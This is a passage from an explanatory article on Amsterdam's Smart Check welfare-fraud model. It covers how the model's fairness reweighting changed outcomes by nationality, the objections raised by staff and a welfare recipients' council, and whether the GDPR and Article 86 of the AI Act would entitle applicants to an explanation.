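The curves, combined with data on each group, could also explain a gap in average scores, as in Begley and colleagues' decomposition. Suppose having three addresses adds 0.6 to the log-odds, and 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 15% of Dutch applicants have that many. This feature then adds 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 to the gap in average log-odds. The city already had nationality data for its bias tests.

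The gap in wrongful flags depends on how many people in each group score above 0.56 and on what investigators then find, so it could not be seen from the curves alone. The reweighted model had the same curves in the tests and in the pilot, but the results by nationality went from nearly equal to worse for Dutch applicants. The city had to check outcomes by group to detect the change.

Lighthouse Reports compares group outcomes before and after reweighting, but its methodology does not show how the curves changed, which would be useful to know. They must have changed somehow, because the two versions flagged different people. Unlike the reweighted models that Grabowicz and colleagues tested, Smart Check had no input for Z, so reweighting could narrow the gap only by changing the constant or the curves for the other inputs.

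The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, so someone could plot the old and new curves together. Large changes in the curves for features associated with nationality would suggest that the adjustment worked through proxies. One could then run the same applications through both versions and count the people whose main reason for being flagged had changed.

### Staff and welfare recipients

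Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, considered the reweighted model fair enough to continue. After the pilot he admitted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that dropping it meant returning to caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, told the reporters that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

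The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients, had opposed the project from the start and advised the city to stop it in March 2022. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, to the use of so much personal data to find a few irregularities, and to the lack of democratic control. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and other variables but continued the project.

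A more readable model would not have addressed most of these objections. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council wanted to know whether the model was to her "advantage or disadvantage". An applicant could learn from the curves how the model had scored her, but not whether a caseworker would also have flagged her.

Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave subgroups such as migrant women worse off. The published results don't include a test of this, though the wider gap for parents shows that correcting one bias can worsen another.

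### What European law would have an applicant told

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the person could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

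An explainable boosting machine makes such an explanation easy to produce, but the right might not have covered Smart Check. According to the Algorithm Register, there was "no automated decision-making", since employees reviewed every flag. That review may not have been enough to exclude Smart Check, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court treated a score as an automated decision in itself if the company using it draws strongly on it. Whether the right applied would therefore depend largely on how often the first employee rejected Smart Check's flags, and on whether an investigation counts as a significant effect.

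Even if the right applied, the city probably wouldn't have to mention the reweighting, because it changed the weights of past cases, not the new applicant's data. The city could accurately tell her that fewer addresses would have kept her below the cut-off, without mentioning this fairness adjustment. A group threshold would be different, because the system would use her nationality to decide the result. The judgment did not concern a fairness adjustment, so this is an inference from its wording.

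Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The city could tell a refused applicant that Smart Check had flagged her and that investigators had then found undeclared savings. Article 86 does not expressly require the city to describe the reweighting.

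People the city investigated and then cleared might have no right to an explanation under Article 86, unless the investigation itself counts as a decision. Yet wrongful investigations were the harm the city's fairness measure was meant to balance across groups.

The AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86, too late for the people in the pilot. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those used in benefits. The proposal did not change Article 86's start date, but delaying the rules that define high-risk systems could make the right hard to use until those rules apply.

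In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the city's audit office, the city executive promised to look at how to go beyond general public information and tell people personally when an algorithm plays a role in a decision. It did not promise to tell them about fairness adjustments. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) filed open-government requests for the impact assessments and bias analyses of ten Dutch municipalities.

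Public information can also become outdated. The city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. But it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it doesn't mention the pilot's results.
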